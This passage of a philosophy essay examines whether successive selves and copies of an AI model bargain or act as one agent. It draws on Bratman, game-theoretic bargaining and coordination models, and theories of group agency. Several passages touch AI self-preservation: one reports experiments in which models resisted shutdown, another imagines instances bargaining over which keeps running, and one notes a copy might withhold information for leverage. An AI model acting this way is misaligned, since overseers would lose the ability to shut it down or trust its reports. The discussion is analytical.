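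Natalie Gold's approach is to change the question that the tempted person asks. Her example is deciding when to stop eating biscuits, which she prefers to Bratman's example of wine because wine might cloud the drinker's judgement. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, also by Gold, observes that decision theory suggests people will always give in to temptation, so self-control is what needs explaining.

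In team reasoning, a person asks what everyone in the group should do and then does her part, rather than asking what she should do given what the others will do. When the reasoning is applied to one person over time, the team consists of her selves at different times. In the table of ten choices, a self who takes the others' conduct as given prefers the 9 in both columns. A self who asks what all ten should do compares 50 with 49.5 and waits, without making an offer or fearing punishment. She does need to trust that the other selves will reason the same way, but selves can anticipate each other's reasoning without ever meeting.

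It is harder to say what the team wants. In the single choice, if the team's good is the sum of the values at t0 and t1, taking beats waiting by 13.5 (4.5 + 9) to 10 (5 + 5). But if the team also includes the self at t2, who has just received the 10 if she waited and gives no weight to a 9 she has already spent, waiting wins by 20 to 13.5. People on a team could argue about who belongs to it and how to add up their interests, but the self at t1 has to decide both alone, when she most wants the answer to favour taking.

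### Acting together without a bargain

Bratman also compares successive selves to different people, but he does not use the idea of a bargain. He thinks that someone who governs herself over time is, metaphorically, acting together with herself at other times, and he explains this using five conditions for sharing an intention. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) illustrates a slightly different list of conditions with two people who intend to travel to Boston together. The table compares that trip with his case of the candidate with an evening interview.

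| Condition | Two people going to Boston | The candidate, morning and evening |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they go, partly by way of the other's intention | In the morning she intends to act through the intention she will have that evening. In the evening she intends to follow through on the morning's |
| Responsiveness and fit | Each intends to respond to the other and to make the details of their plans fit | In the morning she means her early details to fit those she will add later. In the evening she adds details that fit the early ones |
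| Interdependence | Each will keep the intention only if the other does | The morning's intention depends on her expecting to keep it. The evening's may depend on her having formed it |
| Expected success | Each believes that they will get there if both intentions last | At both times she believes that she will do as planned if her intention lasts |
| Openness | Both can know all of this | She can know all of this at each stage |

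The first condition rules out some ways of getting to Boston. If each traveller plans to throw the other into the boot of the car, they may both arrive, but neither relies on the other's intention to go. A locked box or a rope round the mast fails the same test, because an earlier self who uses one gets the result she wants without needing the later self to intend it.

Bratman calls the comparison partial because influence within the candidate runs only one way. The third condition applies least well. A traveller may keep her intention only while the other does because the trip would be no fun alone, because she needs help boarding the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. In each case, if one traveller drops out, the other can find out and drop out too. The candidate's morning self cannot respond in this way to her evening self. All she can do is decline to form the intention if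 she expects not to keep it. The other conditions apply better because they concern what she intends and believes at each time. Her morning and evening intentions can each be meant to fit the other, even though only the morning's can affect the evening's.

The cathedral builders, an example Bratman takes from Seumas Miller, cooperate under the same limit. The masons who dig the foundations intend for people they will never meet to finish the work, and they leave them plans to fill in. Later masons intend to finish what the first ones began. The first masons can't offer deeper foundations in return for a taller tower, because nobody who could accept is alive yet, and the later masons can't ask them to change the foundations. Bratman still regards building the cathedral as a shared activity.

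Two-way influence isn't enough for acting together either. Bratman uses Margaret Gilbert's example of people who walk side by side along a crowded pavement without colliding. Each constantly adjusts to the others, but they aren't walking together in the way friends on a stroll are. If Bratman is right about both cases, two-way influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Bargaining is more demanding in one respect, because it does need replies. Between people, it often happens within a shared intention, as when two travellers who have agreed to go to Boston argue about which flight to take.

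Sharing an intention doesn't require a promise either, according to Bratman. He imagines a string quartet whose members, after reading Ayn Rand's defense of self-interest, insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together, because each intends that they play the piece and fits her part to the others'. If he is right, a person can act together with her later self without solving the puzzles about promises to herself.

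Without a promise or a threat, the later self needs some other reason to keep her resolution. Bratman considers whether she values steadfastness for its own sake, but this seems to him a mere concern for a tidy mind. He also considers Thomas Kelly's suggestion that people can sensibly want to keep their earlier efforts from being in vain. That would give a reason to a woman who had already made sacrifices for her resolution, but not to one who made it only that morning. Bratman's own answer is that the later self cares about governing herself over time, and that this concern is part of her standpoint when she is tempted.

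Whether the woman waits depends on how much she cares about governing herself over time. At t1, waiting is worth 5 to her, 4 less than taking the 9. If this concern adds 5 to the value of waiting, waiting is worth 10, and she can keep to her plan without acting against her own present view. If it would add only 3, taking the 9 is still worth more. On Bratman's account, the concern then gives waiting no support at all, because it favours a plan only when, with its support, she would endorse the plan at the time of action. He accepts that other ends will sometimes outweigh it. His account can therefore explain how someone waits over a single choice, where Ainslie's needs a long series, but only if she cares enough about governing herself over time.

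### Whether a later self can answer back

The objection to bargaining assumes that each self acts once and never returns. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged a related assumption in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991), arguing that the impulsive self can be strategic too. For example, tonight's self, who wants to stay up, can switch off the alarm to thwart the self who wanted to go running tomorrow morning.

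By itself, this is one more case of an earlier self acting on a later one. It becomes an answer only if the self who wakes tomorrow is the same party as the self who set the alarm this morning. Suppose we count that way, so that a morning self and an evening self each return every day. The morning self can see whether the evening self stopped at one glass, and can leave the bottle in the cupboard or pour it down the sink. The evening self can respond by keeping to the limit or buying more. Over some weeks they might agree on terms, such as wine on Saturdays and early nights in the week, with each ready to retaliate if the other cheats. That would be two-way influence, and it would meet Bratman's demand, because each party is still around to see whether the other has kept its side.

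The parties are now two recurring sets of preferences rather than successive selves. Ferrero, who rejected competing interests along with competing selves, doubted that such a set can make an offer or keep a grudge. The two sets also share one memory, so the evening self can't easily hide a bottle from the morning self, who will remember where it is. If we count each evening's self separately, no self can reply to an earlier one. Tuesday evening's self acts on Wednesday morning's, which acts on Wednesday evening's. The same was true of the two coding agents that took turns on the same files, if each turn began with a fresh context. Treating selves as recurring also doesn't make bargaining possible over choices that come only once. Ulysses passes the Sirens a single time, so the self who hears them has no second night on which to reply.

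Jeanne Peijnenburg, in another of the 2005 commentaries on Ainslie, agrees with him that an action sets a precedent for the future, but claims that it can also shape past selves and their behaviour, and that this further reduces the harm hyperbolic discounting does. One way to understand this is that later events can change what an earlier act amounts to. If a man throws away his cigarettes on Monday, whether he gave up smoking that day or only made another failed attempt depends partly on whether he buys a new packet on Thursday.

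This may well give him a motive on Thursday, much like the wish to redeem earlier efforts. It may also give him one on Monday, if he hopes that the day will turn out to be the start of something. But Thursday's choice doesn't change anything he did or felt on Monday, including when and why he threw the packet away. In bargaining, a reply gives the other party something to respond to, and by Thursday, Monday's self can no longer respond.

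## What changes when the parties can answer each other

Game theorists have worked out in some detail how much it matters that the other party can respond, and four simple models cover most of what is relevant to successive selves and simultaneous copies. The first three assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. This assumption poorly describes how most people regard their own future, and whether it fits copies of an AI model depends on their goals.

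### Giving and getting back

Suppose a giver loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats exchanges of this kind as the most basic model of reciprocity. If Ann and Ben both give, each ends up with 2 points. If neither gives, each has 0. If only Ann gives, she loses 1 and Ben gains 3. Each is 1 point better off giving nothing, whatever the other does, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

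In a chain, each party can give only to the next one and then leaves. What a party receives doesn't depend on what it gives, because the party before it has already acted and the one after it can never give anything back. So self-interested parties give nothing, although everyone after the first would be better off if they all gave.

Two parties who keep meeting can do better. Let δ be the weight each puts on the next round compared with this one. Suppose Ann plays grim trigger, which means she gives until Ben first withholds and never gives again after that. If Ben always gives, he gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). If he stops, he gets 3 today and nothing afterwards. Giving is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. Ann could also use the milder tit for tat, which copies the other's last move. If Ben withholds once and then gives again to restore cooperation, he gains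 1 today and loses 3 in the next round, so the threshold is again 1/3.

*Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) describes both strategies and notes that they need a game with no fixed end. If the players know which round is last, cooperation breaks down in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as it did in the woman's series of exactly ten choices.

Ann and Ben differ from the chain in two ways, because they are present together and they meet repeatedly. The economist Peter Hammond's 1975 "pension game" separates these differences. As Rangel (2003) describes it in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, people live for two periods, have an income only when young, and cannot save. The young can give to the old. In the numbers used here, giving costs the giver 1 and benefits the receiver 3. Nobody gives to the person who gave to them, but the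 young can agree to support only those old people who paid when they were young. A young person then compares getting nothing with paying 1 now for 3 later, and she pays if she weights her old age at least 1/3 as much as her youth.

The threshold is the same as for Ann and Ben, even though no two people in the pension game meet twice. The game works only if someone who failed to give is still around and still needs something when the next person decides, whereas in the chain, anyone who failed to give is gone by then.

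It also needs good records. A young person who refuses to support an old defaulter has done the right thing, and her successor must be able to distinguish her from someone who was merely selfish. Rangel reports a result by Venkataraman Bhaskar that if each generation can see only a fixed number of its predecessors, nobody gives in any equilibrium where people don't randomize. In rough outline, suppose everyone can see the last five decisions. The oldest of the five won't affect what a young person does, because the successor who will reward or punish her cannot see it and will treat her the same either way. So everyone in effect responds to at most four decisions, and the same argument reduces four to three and eventually to none. Self-interested instances in a team that replaced its members one at a time would face this problem unless they had a log that went back to the beginning.

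Members of such a group can come and go on different schedules. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) gives an example in which one player is replaced in odd-numbered periods and two others in even-numbered ones. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that groups whose members' stays overlap can sustain cooperation if the members are patient or stay long enough. A member in its last period still has no incentive to contribute, but cooperation doesn't collapse, because the others have more periods ahead.

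Overlap is not enough, however, if everything of value passes forward. In Rangel's own model, people live for three periods and always overlap, but if their only decision is how much to invest in future generations, self-interested people invest nothing. They will invest if the young make pensions conditional on it. With δ = 0.9, a pension of 3 is worth 2.7 to a young person and costs her 1 to earn, which leaves a surplus of 1.7. She will therefore spend up to 1.7 on the future rather than lose her pension. This limit doesn't depend on how much good the investment does, so a poor project that costs 1.5 can get funding when an excellent one that costs 2 cannot. If a law guaranteed everyone the pension, the young could no longer threaten to withhold it, and people would stop investing.

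A person's later self has no pension to withhold from an earlier self. The closest equivalent is the loan the woman took at t0 for her later self to repay, and Rangel explains in a footnote why such arrangements fail between generations. If the present generation could bind future ones to pay for what it does for them, it would take the payment without making the investment, just as the woman could borrow and still lock the box. He says a fair exchange would need face-to-face bargaining and binding contracts.

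People still do a great deal for their later selves, because they care about them. Rangel allows for this too. If each generation values the next one's welfare for its own sake, the whole line behaves like a single long-lived agent and has no exchange problem to solve. In the chain, a party that weights its successor's payoff at more than 1/3 of its own will give without any prospect of return. The woman who halves future rewards would therefore give, since she gives up 1 to provide her later self with a benefit of 3, which is worth 1.5 to her now.

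### Dividing a prize

Suppose Ann and Ben can have a prize worth 1 if they agree on how to split it. Ann makes one offer, and if Ben refuses it, neither gets anything. A self-interested Ben will accept any positive amount, so Ann keeps nearly all of the prize.

If Ben can make one counter-offer, in a second round that both weight at 0.9, he can refuse Ann's offer and demand nearly the whole prize, which is worth 0.9 to him in the first round. Ann must therefore offer him 0.9 at the start and keep 0.1. Being able to reply once raises his share from almost nothing to 90 per cent. The advantage goes to whoever can make the last offer, so if Ann could answer his counter-offer with a final one of her own, her share would go back up to 0.91.

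Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out what happens when nobody has the last word and the two take turns for as long as they like. Let x be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. Ben can refuse and make the next offer himself, which is worth 0.9x to him now, so Ann has to offer him that much. She keeps

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53.

Ben gets about 0.47, and he accepts at once. Neither makes a counter-offer, but their ability to make one changes the split from nearly everything for Ann to almost half each.

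If the two discount the future differently, at d₁ for Ann and d₂ for Ben, her share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If Ben weighted the next round at only 0.5, she would get about 0.91, because he would lose much more by waiting than she would. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player loses a fixed amount for every round of delay, and the results are more extreme. If Ann's loss per round is smaller than Ben's, she gets the whole prize. If Ben's is smaller, she gets only a share equal to his loss, such as 0.02 if he loses 0.02 per round.

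Like Ben in the first version, a later self who inherits a plan can refuse it but can't reply. Refusal gives her some protection. At t1 the woman can take the 9, and she values waiting at only 5, so her earlier self might have to add a treat at t1 worth a little over 4 to get her to wait. But she can't hold out for a treat worth 6, because her earlier self is no longer there to improve the offer, as Ann is when Ben can reply.

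### Committing first

In the game of chicken, each player wants to hold firm while the other yields, but if both hold firm, they both get their worst result.

| | Ben yields | Ben holds firm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Ann yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann holds firm** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann commits to holding firm, and Ben sees this before he chooses, he can get 1 by yielding or 0 by holding firm. He yields, and Ann gets 3 because she gave up her option to yield. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* credits Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how less freedom of choice can help a negotiator. The same paper considers a responder who can commit in advance to refusing low offers. If Ben has committed to refusing anything below 0.99 of the prize, Ann does best to offer him 0.99, so he is in effect the one making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

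Ann's commitment works because Ben can no longer change what she does. Before she made it, each could have affected the other. Afterwards, only she can affect him, just as influence between successive selves always runs from the earlier to the later. Schelling's alarm clock across the room works the same way, since the sleeper can't change last night's decision to put it there.

Unlike successive selves, Ann and Ben can both commit at once. If each commits before seeing what the other has done, both get 0, because neither can back out of the commitment they made in order to win. If they instead choose independently without committing, and nothing tells them apart, the equilibrium is for each to hold firm half the time, since holding firm and yielding then both bring 1.5 on average. They collide in a quarter of their encounters and do worse on average than if both had yielded.

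In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share of the prize before each round, with the commitment lasting for that round. They assumed that committing slightly reduces a player's payoff, and that committing to a larger share reduces it more. As the number of possible rounds grows and this reduction shrinks towards zero, Rubinstein's split is reversed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player who makes the first offer gets about 0.47 of the prize and the other gets 0.53. So whether making the first offer is an advantage depends on what else the parties can do, and on whether they can do it before the offer arrives.

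### Picking different tasks

The fourth model involves no conflict. Two copies of an AI model have two tasks to do, and the project succeeds only if they pick different ones. Neither copy prefers one task over the other. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study this as the XOR game in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. The game is named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

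If the copies are deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) and receive the same input, they always pick the same task and the project always fails. More training doesn't help, because whatever changes one copy's choice changes the other's in the same way. Patil and colleagues trace the general point to Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that identical processors with no names or other distinguishing marks cannot break this kind of symmetry deterministically.

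If each copy tosses a coin, they succeed half the time. The success rate falls quickly as the team grows. Three copies that choose at random among three tasks cover all of them in 6 cases out of 27, or 22 per cent, and five copies with five tasks do so less than 4 per cent of the time.

Trying to predict the other copy doesn't help much either. *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out that an agent predicting an identical agent only reproduces its own uncertainty. If it sees no reason to prefer either task, it will predict that the other sees none. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of language models in games where they had to match and games where they had to differ, and concluded that identical reasoning helps in the first kind and gets in the way in the second. Two copies that both tend to return a list, for example, will agree on a list without consulting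 each other. For dividing labour, *Theory of Scene* proposes that agents rely on their situation. Two robots could each go to the nearer of two doors, provided they aren't standing in the same place.

If only one of two copies can send messages, it can settle who does what with a single message saying that it is taking the first task, and the other copy takes the second. But if both can send and nothing distinguishes them, both may announce at the same moment that they are taking the first task, leaving the assignment unsettled. In the solution that Patil and colleagues adopt, each copy draws a random number and sends it to the others, and the numbers determine the copies' order. If each number is ten random binary digits, two copies will draw the same one about once in a thousand times. Small networks trained to use such numbers succeeded every time with two copies and two tasks, while the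 deterministic methods in the comparison succeeded about half the time.

Identical copies could also take turns choosing tasks, so that the second copy sees which tasks the first has left. But they would first have to agree on who goes first, and Patil and colleagues prove that the chance that they can agree on an order equals the chance that they all pick different tasks.

A person's successive selves don't have this difficulty, because they act one after the other. Someone with two chores for the weekend can do either on Saturday and see on Sunday which one is left. The same is true of an instance that picks up the files of one that has ended. Neither pair needs a random number or a reply, so in this model the parties with one-way influence are better off than two simultaneous copies that can communicate but have no set order.

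Instances in use are rarely identical. Their outputs usually involve some randomness, they start at slightly different times, and a developer can label one "worker 1" and give it the first task. But near-copies can still interfere with each other, as the two agents did when they saved their answers under "eighth_term" within seconds of each other.

### What copies could bargain over

The copies with two tasks have nothing to bargain over, because neither would give anything up to get one task instead of the other. The first three models contain conflict only because each party cares about its own payoff alone. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben are copies that share one goal, and that each values the other's payoff as much as its own. Each will then give whenever it can, even in a chain, because every gift turns 1 into 3. They won't care how they split the prize, but delay would reduce their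 total payoff, so Ben accepts whatever Ann first offers. In chicken, every outcome except a collision gives them a total of 4, so they can both yield and neither has any use for a commitment.

Instances with the same weights don't necessarily share a goal. An instance's goal depends partly on its context, and two instances can have conflicting goals even if their instructions are identical. Sinishaw and colleagues told each copy to maximise its own reward, but "its own" refers to a different copy in each case. *Theory of Scene* describes a similar conflict over a shared resource. Each agent earns a reward for what it harvests, so if it predicts that the others will harvest, it has a reason to harvest first, and the resource collapses. If the reward were for the group's total harvest over time, the same prediction would be a reason to hold back. Conversely, an instance told to write a program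 and an instance told to look for faults in it may be working for the same result despite their different instructions.

A clearer source of conflict is that copies may have different principals, the people or organisations they act for. Suppose two developers want different formats for some shared data, and each has a copy of the same model working for her. Each copy scores 3 if both use its own developer's format, 2 if both use the other developer's, and 0 if they use different formats. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Both copies gain from matching, but their interests conflict over which format to use. If they choose independently, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to pick its own developer's format with probability 3/5. They then choose different formats 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 a copy scores when both use the other developer's format.

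If the copies can exchange messages, they have better options. They could toss a coin, which would bring each of them 2.5 on average. Or one could accept the other's format in this file in return for choosing the format in the next. That would be an ordinary bargain, whose terms either side could refuse or try to improve. But these options depend on how much discretion the developers have left their agents. If each developer has told her agent that the format must not change, both agents arrive already committed, like Ann and Ben when they collide, and talking won't allow either to give way. One of them would have to go back to its developer and ask.

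Differences in information are less likely to cause a real conflict of interest. Two copies that want to fix the same fault may disagree about the cause because one has read the database log and the other the network log. Neither gains anything if the other gives way and turns out to have been right, so they do best to pool what they know. But if their interests already conflict, a copy may have a reason to withhold information. A copy whose developer would be happy with either format, for example, could keep quiet about this so that it can present its agreement as a concession and ask for something in return.

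Copies could also conflict over which of them continues. Suppose a machine has room for only one of two instances. If the goal of each is to get the work done, they only have to work out which is better placed to finish it, perhaps because its context contains more of what is needed. If the goal of each is to keep running or to have its own task finished, they have something to bargain over, even if they are alike in every other way. Whether any existing model has such a goal is a separate question. An instance that did could agree to stop if the other promised to finish the stopped instance's task first. Once it had stopped, though, it couldn't check whether the other kept the promise.

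## Whether two-way influence makes instances separate agents

Two copies that haggle over which of them keeps running look like two agents. It is tempting to go further and conclude that any instances that can answer each other are separate agents. The argument would run like this:

- Instances that can answer each other negotiate.
- Negotiation needs two standpoints, where a standpoint is a set of beliefs and aims from which someone decides what to do.
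- Two standpoints belong to two agents.
- So instances that can answer each other are separate agents.

The word "negotiate" is ambiguous. It can mean settling a difference by exchanging messages, which instances clearly do, but this doesn't require two standpoints. A novelist who can't decide on an ending can write out the case for each one and reply to it, and is still one person. "Negotiate" can also mean bargaining between parties whose interests partly conflict. That does require two standpoints, but copies that want the same result may never do it.

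Two standpoints probably need not belong to two agents, either. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a game in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player within a single context. Each player has its own objective, and training adjusts the model's choices for red according to red's rewards alone. If red offered blue a truce and blue replied, the exchange and the conflict of interest would both occur inside one instance. We might call the players three agents, or one system acting three parts. The same post describes the opposite arrangement, in which two instances learn to pursue one aim. They work on different parts of a mathematical problem, and training rewards both only if their combined efforts solve it.

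### Direction of influence and number of agents

If the direction of influence settled the number of agents, some of the cells in this table would be empty.

| | One-way influence | Two-way influence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **One agent** | A person over time, whose morning resolve can affect her evening but not the reverse | The two halves of an intact brain, which constantly exchange signals |
| **Several agents** | Cathedral builders, whose early masons shape the work of masons they never meet | Two people haggling over a price |

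The hagglers differ from the halves of the brain because the buyer and the seller want different things, and each decides based on her own beliefs and aims. They would still be two agents even if they could not communicate.

The brain is the least secure entry, since one could object that half a brain can't be a party to anything. But surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves, usually to treat epilepsy, and philosophers disagree about how many agents are left. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Elizabeth Schechter argues that such a patient has two centres of agency, and that there are therefore two agents. She argues this because each half still forms intentions, but the patient can no longer combine the two sets in practical reasoning. If she is right, cutting a two-way channel turned one agent into two, which is the opposite of what the argument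 about negotiation would lead us to expect.

The halves can still affect each other indirectly. In one early observation, a patient's left hemisphere guessed a number aloud, and the right hemisphere pointed up or down with the left hand until the guess was correct. This could have been a guessing game between two players, or the patient may have known the number all along and used the gestures to help himself say it.

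Later tests also count against there being two agents. Oxford University Press (2017) reports that patients could indicate a stimulus anywhere in their visual field with either hand, and interprets this as a sign that one conscious agent controls the whole body. But the patients could not compare a stimulus on one side with one on the other. Schechter herself doesn't think that a patient is two people. According to WashU's *Splitting the difference* (2018), she holds that two people can interact, and think of themselves, in ways that the two hemispheres cannot. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says she gives too little attention to the possibility that a patient might have one mind most of the time and two while an experiment restricts the flow of information.

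### Counting two copies

Suppose two copies of a model are building a booking system for a clinic. They have the same goal, a system that works well, and they share a log of what they have found and done. One copy wants the system to confirm every booking immediately, because patients complain about waiting. The other wants it to collect requests and confirm them overnight, because the clinic's two reception desks keep giving the same appointment to different patients. After a few messages, they agree that the system should confirm bookings immediately but lock an appointment while either desk is dealing with it.

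*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes identifying the AI agents that the law should hold responsible for harm by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds, or transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law must treat them as one agent and punish both. The twins could talk to each other just as much in either case, so how much they talk doesn't determine whether the law should treat them as one agent or two.

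By this test, the copies at the clinic are probably one agent. If they had misused patients' records, shutting down one of them would not deter either, because the other could finish the system, which is all either wants. A threat to cancel the project would deter both. They disagreed only about how to finish the system, and their messages brought their beliefs into agreement.

The answer changes if each copy's goal refers to that copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call such goals indexical, and give the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If each copy wanted to be the one whose design the clinic used, there would be two agents, even if the copies sent identical messages. Arbel and colleagues admit that behaviour can mislead here, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

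A little evidence bears on whether models care what happens to their copies. The article cites experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models they were about to be shut down. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. The article suggests that some models therefore extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the models may have resisted more because the added words made the shutdown sound more serious.

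A model's idea of which group it belongs to can also be shallow. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a single sentence in the prompt told a model which group its peers belonged to. Membership of an invented group with no content influenced the model's answers more than a real difference of architecture or species did. The peers were scripted and could not reply, so the result may not carry over to working teams, but it is a reason not to count agents by asking a model whom it regards as "us".

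### Pooling reasons

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, holds that the number of agents depends on how they deliberate. On her account, an agent exists where there is a commitment to working out what would be best given everything that agent thinks. This commitment takes effort and has no naturally fixed boundaries, so it may cover a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several.

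Her example of several people deliberating as one agent is the Manhattan Project. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted that they had to work out the significance of their results together. He told them to pool their findings at joint meetings and see what followed from all of them, rather than arrive with conclusions to defend. They were to do this even though some scientists would not have accepted some of those findings working alone.

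Rovane's philosophy department at Columbia faced a similar task when it reviewed its PhD requirements. She wanted to require only the dissertation, while colleagues proposed requirements in logic, history and foreign languages, as well as various examinations. If the department had simply voted, it could have given a student who asked why she had to learn German no answer except the result of the vote. To have a reason of its own, the department had to weigh everything its members brought forward. Rovane thinks that some of her thoughts in those meetings belonged to the department's point of view, and that her remaining thoughts made up a point of view somewhat smaller than a whole human being's.

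On this account, the copies at the clinic are one agent if they considered what would be best given both the complaints and the double bookings, and two if each defended its own design until they compromised. Their solution suggests they are one agent, because locking the appointment deals with both problems. A compromise, such as confirming bookings twice a day, would have left patients waiting.

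The copies may also lack the divided life that Rovane describes in people. She had concerns outside her department. A copy created only to build the booking system may have no other concerns, in which case pooling would leave no smaller agent beside the joint one. A copy that also worked for another client would be more like her.

On this view, the number of agents depends on how the copies behave, which is a matter of degree. *Why do individuals matter?*, which also presents this view, accepts that people who work together on anything achieve some of the unity of an individual person. So there may be no exact point at which the copies stop persuading each other and start thinking as one.

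### Groups that leave their members intact

Christian List and Philip Pettit agree with Rovane that a group can be an agent in its own right, but they think its members remain agents too. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Rovane finds the view that both the group and its members are agents unstable, because she thinks the thoughts that make up the group's point of view can't also belong to its members' separate points of view.

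List and Pettit do not set a very high standard for being an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that List requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Pettit's example is a robot that finds bottles lying on their sides and sets them upright, adjusting to each bottle's size and position. A copy that reads the clinic's files and edits its software towards a goal seems to qualify. If the pair also qualifies, there are three agents: the two copies and the group they form.

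But a group needs more than capable members. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

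Each judge is consistent, but the majority orders a retrial while rejecting both grounds for one. The court can avoid this by voting only on the grounds and letting those votes determine the result. Rovane says List and Pettit also suggest straw polls, so members can see what result their votes are leading to. Three copies that settled the clinic's design by majority vote could be inconsistent in the same way.

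For two copies to form a single agent, they would have to hold a consistent set of decisions over time and act on them. Settling one dispute would not be enough. For example, if an earlier part of the system tells patients they will hear back the next morning, and this no longer fits what the copies have decided, one of them would have to notice and change the message.

*Accounting for groups* questions whether List and Pettit's theory describes real groups. It examines how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgements, and argues that the board could depart from the theory's conditions in ways that individual members' conduct readily explains. An apparent group agent may therefore turn out to be several people influencing one another. The log and messages would make the pair at the clinic easier to inspect, although they show only what each copy wrote.

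Bratman would describe the copies as two agents with a shared intention, if they can form plans at all. People can bargain within a shared intention, so the dispute about confirming bookings would be a normal part of acting together. He also allows participants to have different reasons for taking part.

But we can't use Bratman's conditions to show that there are two agents, because he assumes separate planners and explains what joins them. If we had other grounds for thinking the copies were one agent, we could describe the same messages as that agent deliberating.

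The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a different view, on which a shared intention belongs to whatever "we" refers to, so people who act together form a group that literally has intentions. On this view, the pair at the clinic would be an agent, but so would friends who run to a shelter together when it starts to rain. This standard is much lower than List and Pettit's, and meeting it is little indication of whether the copies' decisions are consistent with one another.

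### When exchange resembles one mind's deliberation

Of these accounts, Rovane's gives the largest role to replies, which on her view can help make the copies one agent. This supports a common response to the argument about negotiation, which is that if copies exchange information quickly and fully enough, their messages are like the thoughts of one mind.

Whether instances form a single agent depends on whether the considerations relevant to a decision are brought together in time to inform it. Fast communication is weak evidence of this. Rival firms' trading programs can exchange offers thousands of times a second and remain rivals, while an academic department can take months to think something through together.

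Whether two copies that influence each other are separate agents depends partly on how much information can pass between them. If each copy has read 50,000 words of files and notes and sends the other a 200-word message, each receives only 0.4 per cent as much text as the other has read. That may be enough if the message contains everything relevant, but the sender has to judge what is relevant before knowing what the other has found. Within one context, a later step can go back to a detail that seemed unimportant earlier, whereas a separate copy can go back only to what the other sent or logged.

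The patients who could respond to a stimulus on either side but couldn't compare the two show how such a gap might go unnoticed. Two copies could coordinate well, dividing the work and never overwriting each other's files, without either knowing about both the complaints and the double bookings. The two problems would then never be weighed against each other.

An experimenter could check for this by giving a fresh instance both contexts in full and asking it for a decision. If it regularly chose a different design from the one the pair chose, the pair had probably failed to share something important. The comparison would need many runs, because even a single instance can give different answers to the same question. The experimenter would also have to allow for the fresh instance losing track of details in such a long text.

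Shared memory could make up for brief messages. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* suggests that we might sometimes think of all the contexts that use one memory as a single AI. If the weights don't change, that memory may be the only lasting place where the AI's knowledge and plans can develop. But access to the same record isn't enough to make two agents one. A divorcing couple can share a calendar, and the two agents that saved different answers under "eighth_term" shared a store.

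For the log to work like one mind's memory, each copy would have to consult it before acting and treat the entries as its own starting points. If the log records a decision to confirm bookings at once, a copy would build on that decision without asking its peer to argue for it again. A copy that found a mistake would correct the entry and could rely on the other copy to act on the correction. Neither copy could withhold relevant facts to get its way. A person can forget facts or avoid thinking about them, but she can't gain an advantage over herself by leaving them out of a message.

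The power to veto a decision is harder to reconcile with the copies being one mind. A person's doubt can stop her from going ahead, but if she finds it groundless, it no longer counts against the plan. A veto could work in the same way if it made both copies examine an objection and lapsed once they had answered it. They would need to use the same pooled reasons to decide whether they had answered it. If they couldn't decide, they might be stuck, but a single person can be undecided too.

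A copy that could keep blocking a design whatever the reasons could bargain by asking for something in return for lifting its veto. It would have no motive to bargain while it shared the other copy's goal, but it would have one if the manager of one reception desk had told it to protect that desk's interests. If only one copy had such a veto, the other might be only an adviser whose suggestions needed approval.

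The number of agents could therefore change during a job. Two copies might start separately, pool their reasons for an afternoon, and become opponents when one received new instructions. That would make it hard for courts to decide whom to penalise months later. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. They would sometimes misjudge this, but Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and disappear. Courts could then penalise the A-corp without deciding how many agents were inside it.

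## Experiments with people who can or cannot reply

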